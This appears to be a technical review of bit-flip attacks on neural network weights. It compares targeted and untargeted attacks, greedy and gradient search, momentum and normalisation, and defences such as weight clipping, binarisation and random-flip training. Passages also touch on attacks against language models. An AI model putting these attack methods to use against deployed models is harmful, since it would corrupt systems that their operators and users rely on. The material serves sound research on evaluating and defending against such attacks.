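Testing with too few flips can hide a failure. Two of the three failed networks have error rates of about 10.4% with 80 flips, like the successful networks, but their error rates jump to about 86% with 160 flips. In the successful networks, the attack mostly causes about another tenth of the images to be misclassified at a time, as if the attacker had to suppress one digit after another. The small first convolutional layer is a likely weak spot in the failed networks, and the clipped digit network was also most vulnerable there.

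### Stronger training attacks on harder images

Targets did not bring the same benefit on CIFAR-10, where Stutz and colleagues trained one targeted network with a training budget of 480 flips. Clean error is the error before any flips.

| Training | Clean error | 160 test flips | 320 test flips | 480 test flips | 640 test flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
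| Clipping and random flips | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Untargeted, 160 flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |
| Untargeted, 320 flips | 5.78% | 15.27% | 42.79% | 70.56% | 91.13% |
| Untargeted, 480 flips | 5.99% | 15.41% | 44.66% | 83.39% | 91.47% |
| Random target, 480 flips | 7.46% | 21.20% | 49.00% | 70.29% | 78.54% |

At this training budget, training on targeted rather than untargeted attacks raised the clean error from 5.99% to 7.46%. The targeted network did worse against 160 and 320 flips but about 13 points better against 480 and 640. These results are more mixed than Stutz and colleagues' conclusion that targeted training does not improve robustness on CIFAR-10. However, the targeted network does no better at any test budget than the untargeted network trained on 160 flips.

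The comparison also uses a training budget of 480 flips. Untargeted training works worse with 480 flips than with 160, so the attack may be too strong for either network to train against effectively. Nobody appears to have tried targeted training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 160 flips.

Raising the training budget from 160 to 320 flips increased the error against 320 test flips from 26.22% to 42.79%. A larger budget can only make the strongest possible attack stronger, so this result undermines the assumption that training against a weak attack produces a weak defence. Stutz and colleagues suspect that training becomes too difficult with the larger budget and that the network might need more capacity.

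Training with targeted attacks did worse still on TinyImageNet. When training and testing both used 160 flips, the network trained on untargeted attacks had an error of 61.06%, compared with 77.48% for the one trained on targeted attacks. The latter was also worse at the other three test budgets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so a random target lands on any given class only about once in 200 steps, compared with once in ten for the digits. That might explain the poor result on TinyImageNet, but it doesn't explain why targets also did worse on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

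### Defences that need no search

Weight clipping is a strong baseline even without attacks in training. On CIFAR-10, it cut the error against 160 bit flips from 91.18% to 20.48%. The quantisation range shrinks along with the weights, so flipping the top bit still changes a weight by as much relative to that range, and the smaller absolute change does not explain the robustness. When Stutz and colleagues scaled a clipped network's weights back up to the range of an unclipped one, the network kept its robustness.

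They attribute the benefit of weight clipping to redundancy. Minimising cross-entropy pushes the network towards high confidence, which requires large differences between logits. If no single weight may be large, the network has to build these differences from many weights, and losing a few of them matters less. To test this, they reduced the confidence required by using label smoothing, training a network with weights clipped at ±0.15 to give the true class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. With 1% of bits flipped at random, label smoothing raised the error from 13.08% to 29.40%, as the redundancy explanation predicts.

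Random bit error training flips each bit with a fixed probability at every step and minimises the sum of the losses on the clean and flipped weights. On CIFAR-10, a probability of 2% gives about 880,000 flips per step, 110,000 of them in top bits. The resulting network is about as robust as the best attack-trained one against 160 and 480 test flips, but is about eight points worse at 320 and three points worse at 640. A defender can therefore get most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 without searching for harmful bits.

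Random flips work here partly because there are so many of them. *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) derives how closely a random weight change aligns with the gradient. For a network with 5.5 million weights, the formula implies that a small random change typically alters the loss, to first order, by about one three-thousandth as much as a change of the same length along the gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Training with random flips on CIFAR-10 compensates with 5,500 times as many flips as an attack with a budget of 160.

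Choosing the training flips by search matters more on the digits. Training with random flips in 20% of all bits, about 1.7 million, still leaves an error of 81.16% against 240 chosen flips, far above the 30% to 41% of the six successful networks. Stutz and colleagues found the same ranking with the older search that picks a few bits at a time. It needed 754 flips on average to bring the randomly trained digit network to 90% error, and 1,403 for a network trained on 160 adversarial flips. On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of training gave similar results, at 2,253 and 2,187 flips.

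The flips used in training also have to vary. When the group trained a CIFAR-10 network on one fixed pattern covering 2.5% of the bits, it had an error of 7.87% on that pattern. A subset of those flips, covering only 1% of the bits, raised the error to 14.14%. A second network, which also used clipping, had an error of 7.41% on its own pattern and 61.59% on random patterns of the same size. Random targets may therefore help a defender by changing the attack from step to step, even if each attack is no stronger.

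More recent work on hardware noise has studied only random disturbances. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes noisy training and quantisation as common countermeasures on analogue chips, and extends noisy training to noise that changes with temperature. This is useful for handling faults, but it doesn't test how an adversary should choose a target or use momentum.

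### Protection that spreads unevenly

Training against an attack can apparently strengthen layers that the attack is bad at breaking. On the clipped CIFAR-10 network, 320 flips in the first convolutional layer could raise the error to 60.76%, but the untargeted attack on all layers missed this weakness. Stutz and colleagues trained against a shorter version of that attack, with 160 flips. Afterwards, the best attack they found on the first convolutional layer raised the error to only 12.33%.

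Two explanations seem plausible. The training attack runs tens of thousands of times on changing weights, so it may find the vulnerable layer often enough even if most runs miss it. Alternatively, training on almost any large disturbance may make the network more redundant. In either case, a strong defence is only weak evidence that the attack used in training was strong.

The logit layer gained less, with the targeted attack falling from 35.86% to 26.22% and the untargeted attack rising slightly from 23.67% to 25.70%. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking a whole model in training does not strengthen every part of it, so they propose a local version that attacks only the weights a defender wants to protect. For stored bits, that would mean training separately on attacks against the first convolutional layer and the logit layer, and an evaluator should also test the two layers separately.

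### Normalised steps in other training methods

Several training methods use gradient ascent on the weights to increase the loss, without flipping any bits. Zhang and colleagues start from the unchanged weights and take several fixed-length steps, each computed on a new batch. Each step follows the gradient divided by its length under the L2 norm, or the signs of the gradient under the infinity norm. After each step, they project the total change back to within a maximum size and a maximum number of changed weights. They do not test steps without normalisation.

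Adversarial weight perturbation uses a similar step for another purpose. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), the training method disturbs both the images and the weights in order to protect the network against attacks on images. Each layer's weights w may change by v, up to a fraction γ of their own length:

v ← Π( v + η · ‖w‖ · g / ‖g‖ ), with ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖

Here g is the gradient for the layer, η is the step size and Π is the projection. The step is scaled to the layer's weights because a fixed step would affect equivalent networks differently. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged. Dividing each layer's gradient by its largest entry does not solve this problem, because it ignores how large the weights are.

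On CIFAR-10, this method raised accuracy under image attacks from 52.79% to 55.39%. Taking five or ten ascent steps instead of one barely changed the result. Too large a γ made the network hard to train. Random changes worked much worse than adversarial ones, since they had to be about 200 times as large to flatten the loss to a similar degree. This contrasts with the success of random flips on CIFAR-10, but the two experiments measure protection against different attacks.

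Only sharpness-aware minimisation offers a direct comparison of training with and without normalisation. This method, introduced in 2021, takes one step up the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L( w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖ )

The number ρ sets the length of the upward step. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared the normalised step with a version that leaves out the division. Suppose the loss is 5w², with gradient 10w, and that ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.15. The unnormalised upward step goes from w to 2w, where the gradient is 20w, so the update gives w − 3w = −2w and the weight doubles in size each time. The normalised step moves only 0.1, and the weight ends up alternating between 0.3 and −0.3. Ordinary gradient descent with the same η converges.

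Close to a minimum, normalisation has the opposite effect and lengthens the upward step. At w = 0.001, the unnormalised step in this example is 0.001, while the normalised one is still 0.1. Dai and colleagues show on simple models that the longer step lets training keep moving along a continuous set of minima towards better ones, whereas training without normalisation gets stuck. An untargeted weight attack on an accurate network also starts with a small gradient, so this result supports normalising the gradient in the attack's first few steps.

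The evidence does not show that normalisation is essential. Dai and colleagues found that it made the early stages of training two small CIFAR-10 networks more stable, but they note that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen similar performance with and without it on a ResNet in 2022. The method divides the whole gradient by one number, so the result is not evidence about normalising each layer separately. It also takes a single upward step, so there are no earlier gradients for momentum to accumulate.

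### Reliable attacks matter more to defenders

An attacker can run a search many times and keep the best result. If one run in ten succeeds, 80 independent runs will almost certainly include a success. A defender who makes one run per training step gets a strong attack in only one step in ten. Making each run more reliable can therefore matter a great deal in training but hardly change the worst case an evaluator reports.

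The strength of a training attack matters less to the defender than one might think, because the attack must take little compute, vary, and leave the network able to learn. The results from the nine digit networks could be explained by random targets making the attack more reliable or by their adding variety. To tell these apart, one could save a network at several points in training, run each attack many times on each saved copy, and record how often that attack comes close to the strongest one known. Repeating the training with different random seeds would then show whether the more reliable attack also produces the better defence.

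## Evidence from attacks that choose one bit at a time

The evidence so far comes from projected gradient ascent, which updates all the weights together and then cuts the changes back to fit the bit budget. An older family of attacks flips the single bit that looks most damaging, recalculates, and repeats. If a fixed target also helps these attacks, its advantage does not depend on projected gradient ascent.

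### The greedy search

*Bit-Flip Attack* introduced the method for quantised networks. One iteration has three steps:

1. Run the network forwards and backwards on a batch of images, and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every stored bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest derivative, measure the new loss, and restore the bit.
3. Compare these losses across layers and make the most damaging flip permanent.

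The attack repeats this until accuracy is close to random guessing or the iterations run out.

A stored bit is always 0 or 1, but a weight is a weighted sum of its bits, so the chain rule still gives each bit a derivative. For an 8-bit weight w in two's complement with step size Δ:

∂L/∂bᵢ = 2ⁱΔ · ∂L/∂w for the seven lower bits

∂L/∂b₇ = −128Δ · ∂L/∂w for the top bit

The top bit therefore has the largest derivative in every weight, twice that of the next bit. When the attack aims to raise the loss, a mask allows a 0 to become 1 only if the bit's derivative is positive, and a 1 to become 0 only if it is negative.

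In the earlier layer of four weights, with the same gradients, the top bits of a, b, c and d have derivatives of −0.128, 0.64, −0.32 and −0.064. The mask excludes a and d, whose top bits are already 0. The search proposes the top bit of b, the same bit that the projected gradient attack flipped.

This search uses neither momentum nor gradient normalisation, and it has no learning rate to tune. Multiplying a layer's gradient by a positive number would not change the ranking within that layer, and the search compares layers by measured loss. The very small gradients of a confident network therefore do not hinder the search unless rounding turns them into zeros.

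The attack also doesn't need the true labels, because it raises the loss relative to the clean network's own outputs. These must be predicted classes, because with full softmax outputs the gradient p − y would start at exactly zero. With predicted classes as labels, no image counts as misclassified at the start, so a few confident mistakes cannot dominate the first gradient.

Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

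The number of flips needed depends on which images the attacker draws. On CIFAR-10, five runs against an 8-bit ResNet-20 took between 7 and 17 flips to bring accuracy below 11%, and five runs against a ResNet-32 took between 8 and 31. The search rarely undoes an earlier flip. It did so in only one of 60 runs on CIFAR-10, whereas the projected gradient attack can replace any of its flips at every iteration.

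### One class after another

*Bit-Flip Attack* describes the broken network as a "random output generator". Stutz and colleagues ran the attack on their own networks and found that it eventually made the network predict a single class for every image. The loss rose continuously, but the error rose in steps of roughly ten percentage points as the network began assigning the images of one class after another to that single class. Nine steps bring the error to 90%, the same as random guessing, which may be why nobody challenged the earlier description.

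An untargeted search can thus end up where a constant-target attack aims from the start. This supports the view that a constant label is an easy way to reach high error. It also suggests that a fixed target might need fewer flips because the attack can push all the classes towards the same output at once, while the untargeted search gets there class by class.

### Greedy search against projected gradient ascent

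Stutz and colleagues conclude that their attack is more effective and efficient than the greedy one. The table compares the highest errors on three versions of their main CIFAR-10 network, with at most 320 bit flips. The attacks in the first three columns of results could change any layer, except that the greedy search leaves out the parameters of normalisation layers.

| Network | Greedy, untargeted | Gradient, untargeted | Gradient, targeted | Best of all 80 gradient runs |
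|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 89.01% | 8.54% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipped | 24.96% | 24.04% | 35.20% | 60.76% |
| Trained on attacks | 15.53% | 10.01% | 20.20% | 26.22% |

The full set of 80 gradient runs finds stronger attacks than the greedy search on all three networks. But when both methods use an untargeted loss and may attack all layers, the greedy search does better on each network, even though it had five restarts and the gradient attack had ten. On the unclipped network the difference is 80 points.

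The greedy search reached 89.01% without momentum or normalisation. Untargeted weight attacks therefore do not always need these settings, although projected gradient ascent may. The result also confirms that the untargeted loss can lead to a strong attack on this network when the search can use every layer. Measuring the loss after each trial flip probably helps, because it keeps the attack from using up its flips on layers where they have little effect.

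With a smaller budget, the greedy search does worse than the gradient attack. At 160 flips, its highest error on the unclipped network was 34.42%, compared with 91.18% for the best gradient run. The greedy search needed 385 flips on average to reach 90% error.

The gradient attack is much faster per run. A gradient run takes 15 to 20 seconds, while a greedy run with 320 flips, at five flips per iteration, needs 64 iterations and takes one to two minutes. However, the 80 gradient restarts take 20 to 27 minutes in total, while the five greedy restarts take only about 5 to 11. Part of the gradient attack's advantage may come from this extra computation and from the runs restricted to vulnerable layers.

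Stutz and colleagues also quantised the networks differently for the two attacks. For the greedy search, they used the scheme from its official code, which has a range symmetric around zero. For their own attack, they used their more robust scheme. This probably favoured the greedy search. When they flipped 0.5% of the bits at random, a network with a symmetric range had an error of 17.11%, compared with 11.28% for one whose range ran from the smallest to the largest weight in each layer.

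The type of normalisation layer matters even more. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages recorded during training, while group normalisation computes new averages for each image. The table gives the average number of greedy flips needed to reach 90% error on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 54 | 385 |
| Clipped | 213 | 1,725 |

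Stutz and colleagues suspect that the recorded averages no longer fit once the weights have changed. As evidence, they found that with 0.5% of bits flipped at random, recomputing the averages on the test images reduced a batch-normalised network's error from 52.52% to 9.63%.

*Bit-Flip Attack* used ResNets with batch normalisation, so the dozen or so flips it needed cannot be compared with the hundreds that Stutz and colleagues report.

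### Fixing the target in advance

Rakin and colleagues used the same greedy search for a targeted bit-flip attack, T-BFA. It flips bits in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class and picks the layer where the measured loss is lowest. Of the three versions described earlier, one is constant-target and two redirect a single class.

On an 8-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the constant-target version needed 4 flips and the untargeted attack 28, which Rakin and colleagues describe as a sevenfold reduction. But 4 is the average for the easiest of the ten target classes, and the average over all ten is about 5. The untargeted figure is also high. *Bit-Flip Attack* reports 7 to 17 flips, with an average of about 11, on a separately trained ResNet-20. The reduction is therefore somewhere between twofold and fivefold.

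The greedy search ranks bits without regard to the overall length of the gradient, so the longer gradient of the constant-target loss cannot explain why targeted attacks need fewer bit flips. Cancellation between the gradients of different images could still explain it, because cancellation changes the ranking. The class-by-class route of the untargeted search could also explain it.

More than 90% of the constant-target flips fell in the last layer. This is consistent with the argument that the constant-target loss is easiest to minimise there, and with the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, who found the logit layer vulnerable. When Rakin and colleagues prevented their attacks from changing the last layer, the attacks still succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips.

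On ImageNet the comparison goes the other way. The untargeted attack broke an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 13 flips, but the constant-target attack on the same architecture needed 32.6 on average. Two differences may explain this:

- An untargeted search can settle on whichever of the 1,000 classes is easiest to reach, while the targeted attack has to use the class it was given.
- The targeted attack continued until almost every image was in the target class, and it ended with a success rate of 99.78%. An untargeted attack can stop as soon as accuracy is near zero, even if the wrong answers are spread over many classes.

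A fair test would stop both attacks at the same accuracy and try many target classes. Until such a test is run, results from the greedy attacks support an advantage for constant targets with ten classes but not with a thousand.

### From 541 flips to 35 on a binarised network

The most striking figures in favour of targeted attacks come from attacks on binarisation, a defence that stores each weight as a single bit. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this defence. With binarisation, a flip can reverse a weight's sign but cannot make the weight unusually large. Stutz and colleagues write that the untargeted attack needed 541 flips to break the defence on a ResNet-20, while the targeted attack needed 35.

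Rakin and colleagues report that the constant-target attack needed an average of 35.5 bit flips to make a binarised ResNet-20 classify every image as the target class.

The first figure fits He and colleagues' report that binarisation multiplied the number of flips required on ResNet-20 by 19.3. Dividing 541 by 19.3 gives 28, the number of untargeted flips that Rakin and colleagues list for the undefended 8-bit network. Rakin and colleagues also state that they used the same pre-trained CIFAR-10 models and configuration as He and colleagues. The two figures therefore probably come from the same setting and differ mainly in the attacker's goal.

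Stutz and colleagues say the network behind the 541 flips has about 4.3 million weights, while Rakin and colleagues give 0.27 million for their ResNet-20. Quadrupling the width of every layer would produce this 16-fold difference, so the 541 flips may come from a wider network.

Width alone is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference, though. In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, doubling the width of a CIFAR-10 ResNet raised the number of flips T-BFA needed from 9.9 to only 17.9. That experiment redirected single images, so it is only a rough guide to how width affects attacks with other goals.

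If the setting is shared, binarisation protects much better against the untargeted search than against the targeted one:

| Attack | 8-bit network | Binarised network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 28 | 541 | 19 times |
| Constant target | 5.2 | 35.5 | 7 times |

The defence gives some protection, since it increases the number of bit flips needed sevenfold. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge this, although they consider 36 flips feasible for a real attacker. Stutz and colleagues overstate the result when they call the defence ineffective. Evaluating the defence with the untargeted attack alone made it look about 15 times stronger than it was.

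### Why some researchers find targeted attacks harder

Bai and colleagues call targeted attacks more challenging than untargeted ones, but they use "targeted" to mean selective attacks, which must preserve the other predictions. Rakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments show how this requirement makes the attack harder. They made the network classify pictures of hens as geese, first ignoring the other classes and then trying to keep predictions for those classes correct.

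| Network | Accuracy before | Flips, others ignored | Accuracy after | Flips, others preserved | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.23% | 16.7 | 32.13% | 27.3 | 59.48% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 9.3 | 23.74% | 40.3 | 58.33% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.01% | 13.0 | 1.19% | 45.3 | 33.99% |

Both versions use the same source and target classes, so the added flips come from protecting the other classes. This protection multiplies the total number of flips by 1.6 to 4.3, and the attack still damages predictions for those classes. The total also becomes less predictable, and on ResNet-18 its standard deviation across three runs rises from 1.2 flips to 16.7.

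The paper's best-known result is its report that 27 bit flips made ResNet-18 classify every hen picture as a goose. The search used 25 hen pictures, and the researchers tested the attack on the other 25. With 25 successes out of 25, the true success rate could still be as low as about 89% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

On CIFAR-10, preserving other classes does not make the attack harder as consistently. In one comparison on an 8-bit ResNet-20, the selective attack needed slightly fewer flips than the plain one (3.6 against 4.4) but succeeded slightly less often.

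*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* varied λ, which controls how strongly the attack favours preserving other predictions. A higher λ kept more of the other images correct but made the attack fail more often on the chosen image. One would expect this trade-off if preservation is the source of the difficulty.

### Choosing bits through a continuous problem

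The same paper replaces the greedy choice with the continuous relaxation outlined earlier, which lets each bit take intermediate values while requiring the whole list of bits to lie both in a box and on a sphere. For ordinary bits, every flip adds exactly 1 to the squared distance from the clean list b, so a limit of k flips becomes:

‖b − b̂‖² ≤ k

The algorithm alternates between changing b̂ to reduce the loss and pulling it towards the constraints. Suppose two bits are currently 0.8 and 0.4, and ignore the corrections carried over from earlier iterations. The box copy stays at (0.8, 0.4), since both values lie between 0 and 1. The sphere is centred at (0.5, 0.5) with a radius of 0.707, so the sphere copy moves outwards to (1.17, 0.28). The next update pulls b̂ towards both copies, which pushes the first bit towards 1 and the second towards 0. The loss and the flip limit can still push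 either bit the other way.

The algorithm also keeps a running total of how far b̂ has been from each constraint, which pushes b̂ harder towards meeting a constraint if the violation persists. Like momentum, this total accumulates information over iterations, but it sums constraint violations rather than loss gradients. The method uses neither ordinary momentum nor gradient normalisation.

The relaxation outperformed the greedy search, T-BFA, in a test on 1,000 images, each attacked separately. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the relaxation redirected every chosen image with 7.4 flips on average and lowered accuracy on the other images by 0.09 points. T-BFA succeeded on 79.3% of the chosen images and averaged 24.6 flips.

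The relaxation may not be the only reason the method succeeds. The method changes only the last-layer weights that feed the source class and the target class, so with 512 features it chooses from 8,192 bits instead of about 90 million. The logits are also linear in those bits, so the loss is convex and only the constraints make the problem hard. Running the greedy search on the same bits with the same loss would show how much the relaxation contributes.

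### Language models and floating-point weights

Attacks on language models add little evidence about targeted versus untargeted attacks, because many have goals that fit neither category. BitHydra, for example, makes a model write needlessly long answers, so there is no single class to aim for or avoid. Almalky and colleagues do aim for a constant output, but their attack does not use gradients, so momentum and gradient normalisation do not apply to it.

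Greedy search also takes a lot of compute at this scale. A language model with 32 blocks and seven weight matrices per block has 224 matrices, so testing one candidate flip in each would take 224 forward passes for every permanent flip.

Floating-point weights cause a further difficulty because flipping one bit can make a small weight extremely large. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent that sets its scale. In the common 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping the first exponent bit of the weight 0.02 multiplies it by 65,536, giving about 1,311. In formats with eight exponent bits, the same flip multiplies a small weight by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. *Bit-Flip Attack* reports that one such flip in a randomly chosen floating-point weight could break a ResNet-18 completely, which is why the paper concentrates on quantised networks.

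The effect of a bit flip can be estimated by multiplying the slope at the current weight by the size of the change. This estimate fails when the slope changes between the old and new values of the weight. In the earlier example with three classes, the network classifies the image correctly with 99% confidence, and one of the last-layer weights has an input feature equal to 2.

| Flip | Change in the logit | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
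|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit of an 8-bit weight, wrong class | +1.28 | +0.006 | +0.013 |
| First exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, wrong class | +2,621 | +13 | +2,616 |
| First exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, right class | +2,621 | −26 | −0.01 |

For the 8-bit weight, the prediction is too small by a factor of two, which may still give a useful ranking. For the floating-point weight, it is 200 times too small when the flip raises a wrong class and about 2,600 times too large when the flip raises the right one. Momentum and normalisation would not correct this, because they combine or rescale slopes measured at other points without measuring what happens at the end of the jump.

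Testing each flip with a forward pass avoids the error, but the greedy search tests only the flips that the gradient ranks highest. TFL's rule that a flip must keep a weight within its layer's existing range also helps, because a gradient-based score is more informative for smaller changes.

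## Evidence from gradient attacks on inputs

The use of momentum and gradient normalisation in weight attacks comes from attacks on images. Stutz and colleagues call both "best practices" from that field, and credit momentum to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018) and normalisation to *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019). Researchers have compared attack settings on many more networks for image attacks than for weight attacks, but only some of the image-attack results apply to bit flips.

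### Momentum on known and unknown networks

Dong and colleagues start from a correctly classified image x with label y and repeat two updates:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

J is the cross-entropy loss, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The step size α is the largest permitted change to a pixel value, divided by the number of iterations.

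Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm because gradient size varies between iterations, and the division gives every iteration equal weight in the sum. They say any norm would work. The sign function then discards the size of the sum, so each pixel value moves by α. Without momentum, the normalisation would therefore have no effect. Momentum also cannot lengthen a single step here, whereas in the weight attack it can make steps up to ten times as long.

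Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten iterations, μ = 1 and changes of at most 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They attacked one network, then tested the altered pictures on other networks. The table gives the share of pictures misclassified.

| Attacked network | There, no momentum | There, momentum | Other network | There, no momentum | There, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
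| Inception v3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | Inception v4 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception v4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | Inception v3 | 35.8% | 65.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 99.6% | 99.5% | Inception v3 | 37.8% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.6% | 98.5% | Inception v3 | 26.7% | 53.6% |

Momentum roughly doubled the success rate on networks the attacker had not used, but did not improve it on the attacked network. Targeted attacks followed the same pattern. In the supplement to their paper, Dong and colleagues ran targeted attacks on images against six networks at once. The success rate on those six was 99.6% without momentum and 99.5% with it, but on a seventh network, which the attack had not used, momentum raised the rate from 9.0% to 17.6%.

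A stronger attack on a known network is a separate benefit from better transfer to an unknown one. Dong and colleagues suggest that an attack without momentum often settles on changes that exploit a peculiarity of one network, and that momentum avoids this by making the steps steadier. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also attributes the better transfer to steps with a more stable direction. But Stutz and colleagues' attacker has the weights of the attacked network and can exploit that network's peculiarities, so better transfer is no reason to use momentum there.

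The near-perfect success rates leave little room for momentum to help on the attacked network. There was slightly more room in another experiment by Dong and colleagues, which attacked three networks at once by averaging either their losses or their softmax outputs. Without momentum, the attacks succeeded on 93.8% to 99.9% of pictures. Momentum improved seven of the eight results, by up to 3.2 percentage points. This experiment is a closer parallel to a weight attack, in which one set of changes also has to work for many losses at once.

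*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares attacks on 43 networks trained to resist input attacks. Croce and Hein ran projected gradient ascent with and without momentum, at three step sizes each. For all three loss functions, the version that most often left the lowest accuracy used momentum and the middle step size. So momentum can help against a known network, at least with a suitable step size.

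Even with momentum, attacks on four networks that Croce and Hein examined more closely tended to level off at a poor loss whatever the step size. Their own method, Auto-PGD, keeps momentum but adapts the step size. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after 22, 41 and 57 iterations and then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. It then continues from the best point found so far.

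With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six ordinary versions on 32 of the 43 networks. The average gain was small, with accuracy falling to 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the ordinary version that succeeded most often. Replacing cross-entropy with the gap between the true logit and the highest wrong one made a bigger difference, lowering average accuracy under that ordinary version to 50.42%.

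Auto-PGD allows some failed updates before it shortens the step, unlike the backtracking rule that Stutz and colleagues used earlier. Adapting the step size in this way could well improve on their fixed learning rate of 1.

### Normalisation with a limit on changed pixels

The sparse attack in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper may change at most k pixels, but by any amount within the valid colour range. This makes it the closest input attack to one with a bit budget. Each iteration is:

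z = x + η∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x ← Pₖ(z)

The projection Pₖ keeps the changes to the k pixels that bring the image closest to z and restores the other pixels. Stutz and colleagues liken their projection to this one. The pixel version finds the nearest permitted image exactly, because a changed pixel can take any valid value, whereas a single bit flip can change an 8-bit weight to only eight other values.

Normalisation gives the update the same total length however confident the network is. But Croce and Hein divide the whole image's gradient by one number, while Stutz and colleagues normalise each layer separately, using a different norm. An image has no layers to divide a perturbation budget among, so a test of normalisation on images would not show whether the per-layer version helps. The main experiments in the 2019 paper do not test the effect of normalisation, since they compare the normalised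 attack only with other methods.

One of those methods, CornerSearch, uses no gradients. It sets each pixel in turn to extreme colours, measures how far each change moves the network towards each wrong class, and tries random combinations of the most effective changes. The table shows accuracy on 500 test images after each attack.

| Dataset and training | Pixels changed, at most | Gradient attack | CornerSearch |
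|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 15 | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, against small changes to all pixels | 15 | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, against the sparse gradient attack | 15 | 74.6% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, against the sparse gradient attack | 10 | 54.8% | 46.0% |

In the second row, the gradient attack failed on 60% of the images, although a successful attack existed for all of them. Normalisation evidently doesn't prevent such failures. The untargeted weight attack failed in a similar way when it could change every layer of the large unclipped CIFAR-10 network. In both cases, a method that measured the effect of individual changes did much better.

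Later work supports this doubt about the sparse gradient attack. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports that networks trained against it resist stronger sparse attacks poorly. *σ-zero* (2024) avoids the abrupt projection by replacing the count of changed inputs with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to input i. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of an input and a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09, so gradient descent can reduce the count gradually. An attacker could count changed weights in the same way, but would still have to move each one to a value that a single bit flip can produce.

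### Trying each target class in turn

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can aim at a different wrong class in each run and keep whichever run succeeds. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) call this MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Each run maximises z_t − z_y, the target class's logit minus the true class's. They describe the method as an untargeted attack, because the target only guides the search. Stutz and colleagues similarly run their constant-target attack with each of the ten classes as the target and report the highest error.

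Gowal and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using different targets with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. If the input increases, one wrong class gains on the true class but cannot overtake it within the permitted range. If the input decreases, the other wrong class does overtake it. An attack that raises the highest wrong logit moves the input in a direction that depends on the starting point. From random starts, this attack succeeds 50% of the time with one run and 75% of the time with two. Two runs with different targets always succeed.

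A repeat of the comparison used a million random linear classifiers, again with three classes and two runs per attack. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where success was possible, and MultiTargeted succeeded in all of them. When only one wrong class could be reached, the success rate of ordinary attacks fell to 92.39%.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best attack on any linear classifier with any convex set of permitted inputs, provided it makes one run per wrong class. As in the earlier argument about the logit layer, the untargeted loss is convex and can have several local maxima, whereas the gap between two logits is linear, so any local maximum is also global. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary attacks do better.

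On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.03%, the best result on a public leaderboard at the time. On the corresponding MNIST network it lowered accuracy to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned ordinary attack lowered it slightly further, to 88.21%. Tuning an attack can therefore matter as much as choosing its targets. This is a reason for caution about Stutz and colleagues' comparison, because all their untargeted runs used a learning rate of 1.

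Trying different target classes need not take more compute than random restarts, because MultiTargeted divides the same number of runs among the classes. But it needs at least nine runs to cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so Gowal and colleagues suggest trying only the classes with the highest logits when there are many classes.

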